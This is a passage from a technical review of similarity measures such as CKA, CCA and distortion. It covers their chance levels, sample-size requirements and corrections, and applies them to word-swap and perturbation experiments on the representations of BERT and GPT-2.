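### When a few dimensions dominate

The variances of 100 and 1 are plausible. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. One to five "rogue" dimensions dominated in the later layers. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine.

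A rogue dimension whose mean is far from zero pushes all cosines towards 1, which centring prevents. If its variance is also high, it determines which pairs look similar, and centring does not fix that. Timkey and van Schijndel found both problems. After they removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the cosines computed without it explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines. Their results for Euclidean distance were similar.

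These dimensions also correlate strongly with a token's absolute position and with punctuation. A raw distance might therefore respond to a word swap mainly because words have moved, regardless of how the swap affects the grammar. Comparing against a control swap that moves the same number of words equally far corrects for much of this effect. Timkey and van Schijndel recommended standardizing every column, as distortion does.

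CKA is especially vulnerable to high-variance dimensions because it squares the variances. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on average, the highest-variance dimension held about 9% of the total variance (1% to 17% across models) and the top five held about 19%. The paper calls this concentration moderate, which is fair for many purposes, but it can be enough to keep CKA high when most of the representation has changed. If a layer had 768 uncorrelated columns, with one holding 9% of the variance and the others sharing the rest equally, a swap that replaced the other 767 with noise would still leave CKA at about 0.88 in a large sample, even though 91% of the variance had been replaced. Real columns are correlated, so the remaining variance is also concentrated in certain directions, and the effect of one column should be weaker.

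Two studies of recent models suggest that the problem is real. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models of different sizes, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B. The models' middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, although the smaller model scored about 24 on a mathematics test and the larger one 83. In both models, the largest average activation of any column was around 50 times that of the median column. After the researchers removed the top 1% of columns, the best-matching layers were closer to the same relative depth in the two models, and the last layers matched only weakly, at 0.38. They ranked columns by average absolute activation, which is not quite the right criterion for CKA, because centring removes the effect of a column that is large but constant.

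Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, looked at principal components instead of single columns. They measured CKA between neighbouring layers of LLaMA-2 chat models, then applied CCA to only the leading components of the same layers. With the top three components, the CCA scores rose and fell with CKA from layer to layer. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.86 in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, and 0.41 in the other. With the top ten components, the CCA scores no longer followed CKA in the example they plot. In these models, a dip in CKA was therefore mostly a change in two or three directions out of thousands.

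Strong dimensions can also make CKA too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on CKA between two representations that are identical except for strong, irrelevant noise in many dimensions of one of them. The bound is on the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the shared representation occupies and P is the number of samples. For k = 10 and P = 1,000, that is about 0.1.

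### Removing or limiting the strongest dimensions

Chan and colleagues' remedy is to drop the five columns that vary most in the clean text. This has an advantage for word swaps because, if a swap and its control start from the same sentences, both comparisons lose the same five columns.

Dropping the top five columns does not always work. A perturbation may raise the variance of a column outside the top five, and that column will then dominate the perturbed matrix. A strong principal component may also be spread over many columns, so dropping five will not remove it. The number five is also arbitrary, and models differ in their outliers. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that the outlier dimensions of GPT-2 were far larger than those of the other models it examined, and that the Pythia models had far fewer outliers than BERT and its relatives.

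A model may still need a dimension that has been dropped from a similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero in the last four layers and found that those dominating cosine similarity did not dominate the model's predictions to the same degree. However, *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions throughout a model seriously harmed its performance, although this altered less than 0.0001% of its parameters. The two findings are compatible because a dimension can matter a great deal to the model and still contribute too much to a similarity score.

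Instead of dropping columns, *Latent Performance Profiling* keeps the five highest-variance dimensions but clips their values at three standard deviations from the mean. This helps if the variance comes from a few extreme tokens, but has little effect on a column that varies widely for all tokens. One can also standardize every column before computing CKA, which in the three cases would change the scores to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same as mean CCA. Standardizing makes CKA depend on which neurons form the columns, which is a drawback when comparing different models but not when both matrices come from the same layer.

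None of these corrections is clearly best, so CKA is worth computing on the raw activations, on the activations without the top columns, and on standardized activations. If the difference between a swap and its control has the same sign in all three, a few strong columns are unlikely to be causing it.

### Matching the question to the measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
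| How far did the swap move the activations? | Distortion | Does not separate a reversible shift from a loss of information |
| Did the vectors change direction, whatever their length? | Cosine on standardized activations | On raw activations, a few columns can dominate |
| How much of the original variance can a linear map recover after the swap? | R² from linear regression | Needs many more rows than columns |
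| Did the swap affect weak directions as well as strong ones? | The full list of canonical correlations | Noise counts as much as signal |
| Did all the words undergo the same rotation? | Procrustes distance next to plain distance | With few rows, the rotation also fits noise |
| Did the words or sentences keep their relations to one another? | Linear CKA or RSA | Does not register a rotation common to all rows |
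| Do two models, or two layers of different widths, represent the same text alike? | CKA, or SVCCA if linear recoding should not count | The score depends heavily on the strongest directions |

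## How many samples are needed, and what chance looks like

Unrelated activation matrices rarely get a similarity score of zero, and with few samples they can get a perfect score. With only two samples, any two neurons whose activations each differ between the samples have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line passes through any two points. CCA can have the same problem with more samples, because each extra column adds another adjustable weight. With enough columns, some choice of weights will produce any list of values, whatever the activations are.

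### Theorem 1: when width reaches the number of samples

Kornblith and colleagues state this limit as a theorem. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows and p columns, both of rank n, which requires p to be at least n. Let s be a similarity measure that stays the same when any invertible matrix multiplies its first argument. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every matrix Z. The proof constructs a linear map that turns X into Y:

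1. The rows of X are n independent vectors in p dimensions. Add p − n independent rows perpendicular to them, which gives a square, invertible matrix X′. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. A is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y.
4. Since s ignores invertible maps, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The theorem does not apply directly to centred data, because centring reduces the rank to at most n − 1. But the rows of a centred matrix sum to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the others, and any linear map that fits the first n − 1 rows also fits the last. The limit is therefore reached when p equals n − 1.

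Y can be any full-rank matrix, including one of random numbers. Beyond the limit, no summary of the canonical correlations can distinguish a phrase swap from its control, or either from noise. The theorem does not cover CKA, which is invariant only to rotations and uniform rescaling.

### The chance level of CCA

Chance already raises the score well before the limit. Suppose X and Y are independent Gaussian noise with p columns each. After centring, every column is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and Y's columns span p of those dimensions. On average, a random direction has a share p/(n − 1) of its squared length within them, so a regression on Y explains that share of the variance of any direction in X. The mean squared canonical correlation is the average of these shares:

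expected mean squared CCA = p / (n − 1)

If the matrices differ in width, p is the width of the wider one. Correlations among the columns make no difference, because linear mixing doesn't change the canonical correlations.

With 400 sentence vectors of width 768, the columns of each matrix span all 399 available dimensions, so all 399 canonical correlations are 1. Software can hide this by dividing their sum by the number of columns, 768, which gives a score of 0.52. This division may explain why, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), the mean CCA score for unrelated matrices peaks when the width is close to the number of samples and falls for wider matrices.

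With 1,000 sentence vectors, the score expected by chance is 768/999, or about 0.77. Two 768-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space must share at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions, so at least 537 of the correlations are exactly 1. The other 231 have a mean square of about 0.23.

With 10,000 word vectors reduced to 400 components, the expected score falls to 400/9,999, or about 0.04. The leading correlations are still much higher by chance, with the largest at about 0.39 according to random matrix theory, so a few correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 are not evidence of a relation.

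The formula also gives the number of independent rows needed for a chosen chance level:

| Columns | Chance level 0.10 | Chance level 0.05 | Chance level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 501 | 1,001 | 5,001 |
| 400 | 4,001 | 8,001 | 40,001 |
| 768 | 7,681 | 15,361 | 76,801 |

These numbers explain why Alleman and colleagues pooled the words of many sentences and reduced the 768 columns to 400 components. A single sentence of 20 words has only 19 dimensions after centring, so CCA would match it perfectly with almost any other sentence of 20 words. With at least 4,000 rows and 400 components, the chance level in their shuffling experiment was at most 0.10, whereas with all 768 columns it could have been as high as 0.19. Their stated minimum for CCA, about as many samples as dimensions, is too low, because at that point the score is close to 1 for any data.

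PWCCA does not solve the problem, since if every canonical correlation is 1, their weighted average is also 1. SVCCA helps if it keeps few components. With 1,000 sentences, reducing each vector to 50 components lowers the chance level from 0.77 to 0.05, although the score then covers only those components.

### The chance level of CKA

Chance raises ordinary linear CKA too. Take two independent matrices of Gaussian noise in which every column has a variance of 1. The numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², adds up p² squared dot products that average n each, which makes np². In the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖² contains p squared column variances (times n²) that average n(n + 2) and p(p − 1) squared dot products that average n, which makes np(n + p + 1). Dividing one by the other gives:

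chance level of CKA ≈ p / (n + p + 1)

Centring replaces n with n − 1, which barely changes the result. The three cases above give about 0.66, 0.43 and 0.04. Gröger and colleagues derive the numerator similarly and conclude that the chance level grows roughly in proportion to p/n.

Real activations usually have a lower chance level because a few directions hold much of their variance. The p in the formula is then an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squares of those variances. In the earlier example of 768 columns, where one column held 9% of the variance, the effective number is about 109. With 400 samples, this lowers the chance level from 0.66 to about 0.21. The chance level for CCA does not drop in this way, because CCA whitens the data.

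Inflation also affects matrices that are related. If all columns have equal variance and every matching pair has the same correlation, a true CKA of c is measured as roughly (nc + p)/(n + p), where n is the number of rows and p the number of columns. Suppose a phrase swap has a true CKA of 0.80 and its control 0.70. With 400 rows and 768 columns, the measured scores would be about 0.93 and 0.90. With 10,000 rows they would be 0.81 and 0.72. The swap still scores higher than its control in the smaller sample, but the difference is only about a third of its true size. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting, whatever the true value, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows with the number of samples fixed.

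### Debiased CKA

CKA compares two tables of dot products between samples. The diagonal of each table holds every sample's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so unrelated tables look more alike than they are. Setting the diagonal to zero removes most of this inflation, but centring mixes the diagonal into the other entries, so the calculation needs further corrections.

Song and colleagues published the corrected formula in 2012. It estimates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the unnormalized quantity in CKA's numerator. Let K and L be the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 stand for a column of ones. Then:

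HSIC(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 × 1ᵀKL1 / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

The trace tr(KL) sums the products of matching entries, and the other two terms do the centring. Debiased CKA is HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)). For unrelated matrices, this score is close to zero and can be slightly negative, so code should not replace negative values with zero before averaging.

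The correction assumes independent rows. If each row is a word, rows from the same sentence can resemble each other in both matrices, so they may not be independent. The experimenter can use one row per sentence, or compare the score with one computed after shuffling whole sentences in one matrix.

Debiased CKA is still not exactly unbiased. HSIC has an unbiased estimator, but CKA divides one HSIC estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and division generally introduces bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. A correction can reduce the bias, but it often increases the variance.

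Their alternative, the centered kernel distance (CKD), uses subtraction in place of division:

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y)

Each term has an unbiased estimator, so the whole expression does too. Xiong and colleagues show that its variance has a bound of the form C × (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 2/N, M is the number of inputs, N is the number of neurons sampled from each system, and C depends on how extreme the activations are. With 100 neurons per system, going from 100 to 1,000 inputs lowers ε from 0.030 to 0.021, and no number of inputs can bring it below 0.020. They therefore recommend sampling about as many inputs as neurons. Simulations with random networks, image classifiers and recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques broadly supported the predicted scaling.

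This advice suits neuroscience better than word swaps. The bound assumes that neurons are sampled at random, separately for each system. A word-swap experiment instead records every neuron in one layer and uses the same neurons in both matrices, so the experimenter can treat the layer as fixed and sample as many sentences as possible. CKD is also sensitive to the overall scale of the activations. This can be a drawback when comparing models, but within one layer it lets CKD detect a swap that enlarges every activation. Like CKA, CKD is unaffected by rotations.

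### Permuting rows

A permutation test measures the chance level on the actual data instead of relying on a formula for Gaussian noise:

1. Compute the score for the matched matrices.
2. Put the rows of one matrix in random order, which destroys the matching but leaves the values intact, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat K times.
4. Count the permuted scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

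Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 permutations, which allow a p-value as low as 1/201, or about 0.005. For CCA, a program can whiten both matrices once, then for each permutation reorder the rows of one whitened matrix and repeat only the last decomposition.

They also turn the result into a calibrated score. Let τ be the threshold that only about 5% of scores exceed when there is no relation. If the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. Suppose one study finds a mean squared CCA of 0.85 with 1,000 sentence vectors and another finds 0.40 with 10,000 words. If the thresholds are 0.77 and 0.04, the calibrated scores are 0.35 and 0.38, so the two results are nearly the same after adjusting for chance.

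Xiong and colleagues object that setting the zero point empirically does not remove the bias from sampling inputs and neurons. They are right in general, because moving the bottom of the scale does not guarantee correct values higher up. But in the simple CKA example above, subtracting the average chance score and rescaling recovers the true value almost exactly. Gröger and colleagues also found in simulations that their calibrated CKA closely matched a debiased estimator.

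### Permuting whole sentences

Shuffling rows individually is valid only if the rows are exchangeable, and words from the same sentence are not. For mean squared CCA, the average over all row permutations is exactly p/(n − 1) for any data. A word-by-word permutation test therefore cannot detect a rise in the true chance level caused by dependence between words.

Suppose 10,000 words come from 500 sentences of 20 words each, and any two words in a sentence have a correlation of 0.3 on every neuron. Two 400-column matrices from unrelated sentences would then have an expected mean squared CCA correlation of about 0.09, but shuffling individual words would give an estimated chance level of 0.04.

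For grouped samples, Gröger and colleagues suggest permuting the groups. The experimenter keeps the words of each sentence together, in order, and exchanges whole sentences of equal length. The third word of one sentence then lines up with the third word of another, so the chance level includes any similarity due to position alone, as it should. Choosing sentences of only a few different lengths makes the exchange easier.

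Shuffling words only within their own sentences pairs each word with another from the same sentence, which preserves shared information about topic and style. If the real score is higher than the scores from these shuffles, the matrices also share information about individual words.

### Testing a swap against its control

In a word-swap experiment, the altered sentence contains the same words as the original, so their activations will almost certainly be related. Even a careful permutation test of whether they are related is therefore rarely informative. The more useful null hypothesis is that the phrase swap and its control have the same effect.

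If the phrase swap and the control come from the same sentences, the experimenter can test whether their scores differ by more than chance. For each sentence, a coin toss decides whether the phrase-swap rows and the control rows trade places, with every word still matched to itself in the original. The experimenter then recomputes both scores and their difference, and repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of these differences at least as large as the real one, after adding 1 to both the number of such differences and the number of repetitions. Both scores are always computed from the same number of rows and columns, so sample size doesn't favor either one.

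### Fitting on one half and scoring the other

CCA's chance level comes from choosing the weights and measuring the correlation on the same data. Separating the two steps removes most of the problem:

1. Divide the sentences at random into two halves, keeping all versions of a sentence in the same half.
2. On the first half, compute the column means, the reduction to principal components and the canonical weights.
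3. Apply all of these to the second half without refitting, and correlate each pair of weighted sums.
4. Exchange the halves and average the results.

For unrelated matrices, the held-out correlations average about zero. The average should keep their signs, because squaring them or taking absolute values would make the chance level positive again.

Held-out correlations tend to be too low, since the weights partly fit noise in the first half. Ordinary canonical correlations tend to be too high, so a large gap between the two suggests too few samples. Splitting does not solve the problem for very small datasets. With 400 sentence vectors of width 768, the correlations in the first half are perfect, so they can't be used to predict which weights will work on the second half.

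### Bootstrapping over sentences

The bootstrap estimates how much a CCA score would vary with another sample of sentences, whereas a permutation test shows what the score would be if the two matrices were unrelated. Because the bootstrap draws sentences with replacement, some appear more than once in both matrices, and every repeated row makes a chance match easier to find. With 10,000 independent rows and 400 components, resampling raises the chance level from 0.04 to almost 0.08.

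The average of the bootstrapped CCA scores is therefore a poor estimate of the score. The bootstrap is safer for estimating the difference between a swap and its control, if each resample uses the same sentences for both. Repeatedly drawing half the sentences without replacement avoids duplicates, but scores from these smaller samples vary more and have a higher chance level. With held-out CCA, splitting the sentences before resampling prevents copies of one sentence from ending up in both halves.

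For CKD, Xiong and colleagues recommend bootstrapping over inputs and neurons together. They warn that this becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero, and suggest a permutation test or a modified bootstrap for that case. Swapping two neighbouring words could well produce a distance that small.

### Searching over layers

Researchers often compute a score for every layer and report the most striking one. If the 12 layers of BERT gave independent results, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. Comparing every layer of one 12-layer model with every layer of another makes 144 pairs, which would raise the chance to 99.9% under the same assumptions. Real layers resemble each other, so the actual risks are lower, but still above 5%.

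To correct for searching across layers, the experimenter repeats the whole search on permuted data. Each repetition applies the same random order to every layer, recomputes all the scores and records the highest. The real maximum then has to exceed most of these permuted maxima. When comparing a swap with its control, the experimenter uses the same coin tosses for all 12 layers and records the largest difference.

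Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated models with 2 to 128 layers of independent noise. Each layer had eight times as many dimensions as there were samples. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum removed only part of this rise, while calibrating the maximum removed all of it.

They then used the method to re-test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that larger and more capable models develop increasingly similar representations, even when some process images and others text. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 image-text pairs, and took the highest score over all pairs of layers for each pair of models. The table shows how strongly that score correlated with the language model's rank in capability.

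| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models. The last measure is the share of each sample's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both representations. Its chance level is 10/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, and does not depend on model width.

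The debiased CKA row helps separate the two sources of inflation. Removing the bias due to width lowered the trend from 0.86 to 0.65, so the rest of the drop probably comes mainly from the search over layers. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the convergence in global measures largely disappears, which fits debiased CKA better than linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance, so the re-test casts doubt on whether global similarity grows with capability, not on whether vision and language models are similar.

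Comparing word swaps across models carries the same risk, because a wider model will seem less affected by a swap if the number of samples stays fixed. Alleman and colleagues avoided this because all the models they tested had 768 columns.

### Training data also affects similarity

More evaluation sentences make a score more accurate, but the number of training samples can change the true similarity between two models. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied this in two-layer linear networks with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. They trained identical networks on separate noisy datasets that followed the same underlying rule, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

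Similarity rose as the data became less noisy, but it did not rise steadily with the amount of data. When the rule and the noise are equally strong, their formula for the correlation between two networks' learned representations gives about 0.17 with 100 training samples, 0 with 200, 0.5 with 400 and 0.8 with 1,000. The correlation is lowest when the networks have just enough freedom to fit every training sample exactly, including its noise. Umar and Laio report the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real classification data, using a measure based on nearest neighbours instead of CCA or CKA.

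Neither permutation nor debiasing would remove this effect, because the representations really do differ. The effect matters when comparing separately trained models, since a low score may reflect noise in their training data rather than a difference in how they process sentences. It does not affect word-swap comparisons within one trained model.

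## What word-swap experiments have found

The most detailed results come from Alleman and colleagues, who ran all three of their designs on the smaller BERT and measured distortion at every layer. The error bars on their curves are standard errors across 400 examples. They also tried other models and other measures, but published only some of the combinations:

| Experiment | Distortion in BERT | Distortion in four other models | CCA and PWCCA in BERT |
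|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled blocks of words | Reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Phrase swaps and controls | Reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Swaps of neighbouring words | Reported | Reported | Not reported |

The four other models are RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and XLNet. All can use words on both sides of a token, and none has more than 125 million parameters. Testing them shows that the results do not depend on BERT's particular weights, but it does not show whether the results extend to left-to-right models. The evidence for left-to-right models comes from studies with other designs and measures.

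### Deeper layers draw on wider context

Shuffling single words or small blocks distorted BERT's representations from the early layers onwards. Shuffling large blocks caused little distortion until the deeper layers. Most words in a large block keep the same neighbours, so the early layers seem to depend mainly on nearby words, while the deeper layers seem to depend on words further away as well.

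Alleman and colleagues' data do not support their further conclusion that only the early layers build representations from short-range context. Shuffling single words destroys both short-range and long-range context, so the distortion it causes in a deep layer could come from either. A better test would swap words 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, which breaks up neighbours but leaves the overall order almost intact.

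*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar effect of block size with a different measure, the cosine between averaged sentence vectors. In BERT, the cosine fell from 0.890 for blocks of eight words to 0.724 for single words. In T5, another pretrained model, it fell from 0.906 to 0.729. T5's input embeddings, which contain no context, gave a cosine of about 0.90 at every block size, although their average should not depend on word order. Something else, perhaps a change in tokenization, probably lowered all these scores, so the decline is more informative than the starting values.

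The same widening of context appears in a left-to-right model. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, replaced one word at a time in 600-word passages with a plausible alternative. They then measured how much each neuron's activation changed at every distance from the replaced word. In GPT-2, they fitted the decline with distance Δ by a mixture of two curves:

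influence(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The exponential term falls quickly and the power-law term slowly. The median weight of the power-law term, c, rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Both terms declined more slowly in deeper layers. One word after the replacement, the exponential term is at about 1% of its initial size with the median value of b in layer 2, and about half with the value in layer 6. Nine words after the replacement, the power-law term is at about 10% with the median value of a in layer 3, and 31% with the value in layer 12.

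Skrill and Norman-Haignere found longer-range influence in deeper layers of LLaMA and RoBERTa too. In an untrained model, however, a replaced word affected activations about equally at all distances. Like distortion, their measure compares each activation directly with its original value. Reordering and replacement, two quite different perturbations, therefore lead to the same conclusion about depth.

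### Swaps that keep phrases whole

Swapping two phrases distorted BERT's representations less than swapping two spans of the same lengths that crossed phrase boundaries. Alleman and colleagues also found this difference when they measured only the words that were not part of either swap. Those words changed only through their context or, if the two spans differed in length, through a small shift in position, so the effect of breaking a phrase spreads beyond the phrase.

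Alleman and colleagues report CCA results only for this experiment and the block shuffles. They present the CCA and PWCCA results, which did not differ qualitatively, as a replication of the basic effects. They report neither score for swaps of two neighbouring words, so the evidence that tree distance affects BERT's representations comes from the distortion measure.

Even so, CCA can help rule out two explanations for a difference in distortion. A control swap might cause more distortion than a phrase swap only because it shifts all the words' activations in the same way or recodes them linearly, but neither change would lower the CCA score. If the control also gives a lower CCA score, a linear map can recover less of the original activations after the control than after the phrase swap. This assumes that the researchers matched each word to itself before computing CCA, which they do not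 state.

Swapping verb phrases caused more distortion than swapping noun phrases, and in the intermediate layers the number of words moved did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a verb determines how the other words in its clause relate to each other. Another is that swapping two noun phrases often leaves a sentence grammatical.

It is also unclear which verb phrases the experiment used. Alleman and colleagues define a phrase as containing no smaller phrase, which excludes any verb phrase with an object, such as "reflects the gloomy outlook". Yet they describe verb phrases as generally longer than noun phrases. They may have relaxed the definition for this comparison, in which case the longer swaps would also have moved whole noun phrases.

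### Tree distance and co-occurrence

When Alleman and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words, distortion increased with the tree distance between them, and the increase was larger in deeper layers. Any swap can move activations further in deep layers, even after standardization, which would enlarge all differences between swaps. The rank correlation between distortion and tree distance does not depend on this scale, and it also rose with depth. More attention heads, which each compute part of a layer's output, showed a positive correlation in the deeper layers.

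The researchers describe the trends as largely similar across models. ALBERT applies the same layer twelve times, so if its sensitivity to phrases also grows with depth, the growth does not require separate weights for each layer.

Because words in the same phrase tend to occur together, Alleman and colleagues compared swaps within and across phrases before and after controlling for pointwise mutual information (PMI):

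| Layer | Coefficient without PMI | Coefficient with PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.0021 | −0.0011 |
| 1 | −0.0011 | −0.0005 |
| 2 | −0.0074 | −0.0053 |
| 3 | −0.016 | −0.013 |
| 4 | −0.020 | −0.014 |
| 5 | −0.021 | −0.015 |
| 6 | −0.024 | −0.017 |
| 7 | −0.026 | −0.017 |
| 8 | −0.034 | −0.023 |
| 9 | −0.038 | −0.027 |
| 10 | −0.041 | −0.030 |
| 11 | −0.038 | −0.028 |
| 12 | −0.042 | −0.031 |

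The sign of the coefficients depends on how the researchers coded the swaps, which they do not state. Negative coefficients fit a coding of 1 for swaps within a phrase and 0 for swaps across a phrase boundary, because within-phrase swaps caused less distortion.

The size of the coefficient is harder to interpret, because the appendix is inconsistent about the direction of the regression. Its general equation uses distortion to predict the type of swap, but for these results it names the phrase variable as the predictor. If the phrase variable is the predictor, −0.042 means that a within-phrase swap distorts the last layer by 0.042 less than a swap across a phrase boundary.

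The p-values fit this second reading better. Suppose that half the swaps stay within a phrase and that distortion has a standard deviation of 0.1. If distortion were the predictor, a coefficient of −0.042 would need about a million swaps to reach the reported p-value of less than 10⁻¹⁶. The experiment used one swap per sentence, and the Penn Treebank has far fewer than a million sentences. If the phrase variable were the predictor, fewer than 2,000 swaps would be enough.

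On this reading, the effect in the last layer is reliable but small, at about 3% of the distortion expected from unrelated activations. This figure averages over the whole sentence, although only two words moved.

The embedding layer is a useful baseline because no word has yet received information from any other, so a difference between the two types of swap can only come from the words themselves and their positions. The coefficient in this layer is a twentieth of its size in layer 12, and it is no longer significant after controlling for PMI. From layer 2 onwards, controlling for PMI shrinks the coefficients by 19% to 35%, but all of them remain significant. Co-occurrence therefore explains part of the effect of phrase boundaries in BERT, but probably not most of it.

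This control covers only the comparison between swaps within and across phrases. Alleman and colleagues do not report a PMI control for the result that distortion keeps rising as a swap breaks more boundaries. That result is less secure, because words separated by two boundaries may occur together even less often than words separated by one.

### How much of the effect passes through attention

A swap can alter a layer's output by changing the attention weights, or by changing the values that those weights combine. Alleman and colleagues measured the first change with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

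Δa = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log(aᵢⱼ / ãᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j in the original sentence, ãᵢⱼ is the corresponding weight after the swap, and T is the number of tokens. Δa is zero if no weight changes.

After swaps that crossed a phrase boundary, attention changed little or not at all in the early layers and increasingly more towards the final ones. In most cases, the change also grew with tree distance. When Alleman and colleagues controlled for the change in attention (Δa), the correlations between distortion and tree distance became much weaker but did not disappear. Changes in attention thus account for part of the effect of tree distance, and they attribute the rest to distortion inherited from earlier layers.

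The analysis cannot show how large each part is. A layer computes both its attention weights and its values from the previous layer's output, which the swap has already altered, so controlling for Δa may also remove some of the effect that passes through the values. An experimenter could separate the two routes by running the swapped sentence with the attention weights fixed at those from the original sentence and measuring the remaining distortion.

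The formula also does not show whether the researchers restored the original word order before comparing the weights. Suppose a token gives one word a weight of 0.1 and its neighbour a weight of 0.6, and gives each word the same weight after the swap. If the weights are compared by position, they appear to have been exchanged, and the token adds about 0.90 to the sum. This error would be largest for pairs of words with very unequal weights. If such pairs also tend to be far apart in the tree, the error could produce some of the correlation between Δa and tree distance.

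The paper's introduction also claims that early layers attend more between neighbouring words that are close in the tree, and deeper layers more between those that are distant. The attention experiments in the main text do not establish this, because they measure how much the attention weights change after a swap rather than the weights themselves.

### Similarity scores in GPT-2

Chan and colleagues measured CKA between clean and perturbed versions of 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They used the smallest GPT-2 and perturbation strengths of 5%, 30% and 50%. CKA generally fell as the strength increased. It was lowest for random characters and keyboard typos, and stayed comparatively high for shuffled tokens. At 30%, substitutions chosen to make the text hard to predict lowered CKA more than random tokens in the same positions did.

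The comparison of adversarial and random substitutions is the most reliable of these results because both change the same positions. Mismatched tokens help lower the scores for characters and typos, and unchanged tokens before the shuffled stretch help raise the scores for shuffling. If the stretch is placed at random, the share of unchanged rows also falls as shuffling gets stronger, from about 48% at 5% strength to 25% at 50% strength. CKA would therefore decline somewhat with stronger shuffling even if the affected tokens changed by the same amount each time.

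Chance may also have raised the scores. Chan and colleagues cut every passage to 128 tokens, which suggests that they computed CKA one passage at a time. With 128 rows and 109 effective dimensions, as in the earlier example of a layer with one dominant column, two unrelated matrices would have an expected CKA of about 0.46. The paper does not give a chance level, so it is hard to tell how much similarity a "comparatively high" score represents.

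The same study estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. The estimate uses the distances from each token's vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be nearly equal in a space of many dimensions. At higher strengths, random characters and typos lowered the estimate in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other perturbation.

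This measure does not require matching rows, so misaligned tokens cannot affect it. A typo can still change it by splitting a word into more pieces. Typos and random tokens have opposite effects, so the perturbations differ in more than how much they disturb the model.

Another experiment with GPT-2 avoids the problem of unchanged tokens by using only the vector of each sentence's final full stop, which can reflect everything before it. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* used a linear map to predict people's brain responses to 627 sentences from the vectors of GPT2-xl, the largest version. The researchers fitted the map on intact sentences, then applied it to vectors from altered ones.

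| Text given to GPT2-xl | Correlation of predicted with measured brain responses |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| One swap of neighbouring words | 0.32 |
| Three, five or seven swaps | 0.29 |
| Scramble that separates related words | 0.30 |
| Random order with low PMI | 0.28 |
| Reversed sentence | 0.27 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Random list of words | 0.03 |

Reordering the words lowered the correlation by 8% to 24%, whereas removing the content words lowered it by about 83%, so most of the information the map used remained after reordering. Reversal keeps related words close together, yet it lowered the correlation at least as much as the two low-PMI orders did, so loss of co-occurrence is unlikely to explain the drop.

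These scores depend on which information helps to predict brain scans, so a layer could encode grammar that does not affect them. However, the study found that changes that made prediction worse also moved GPT2-xl's representations further from the originals.

### Language-specific units under shuffling

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a model are associated with particular languages. They studied individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features, mainly in Llama-3.2-1B, a left-to-right model with about a billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

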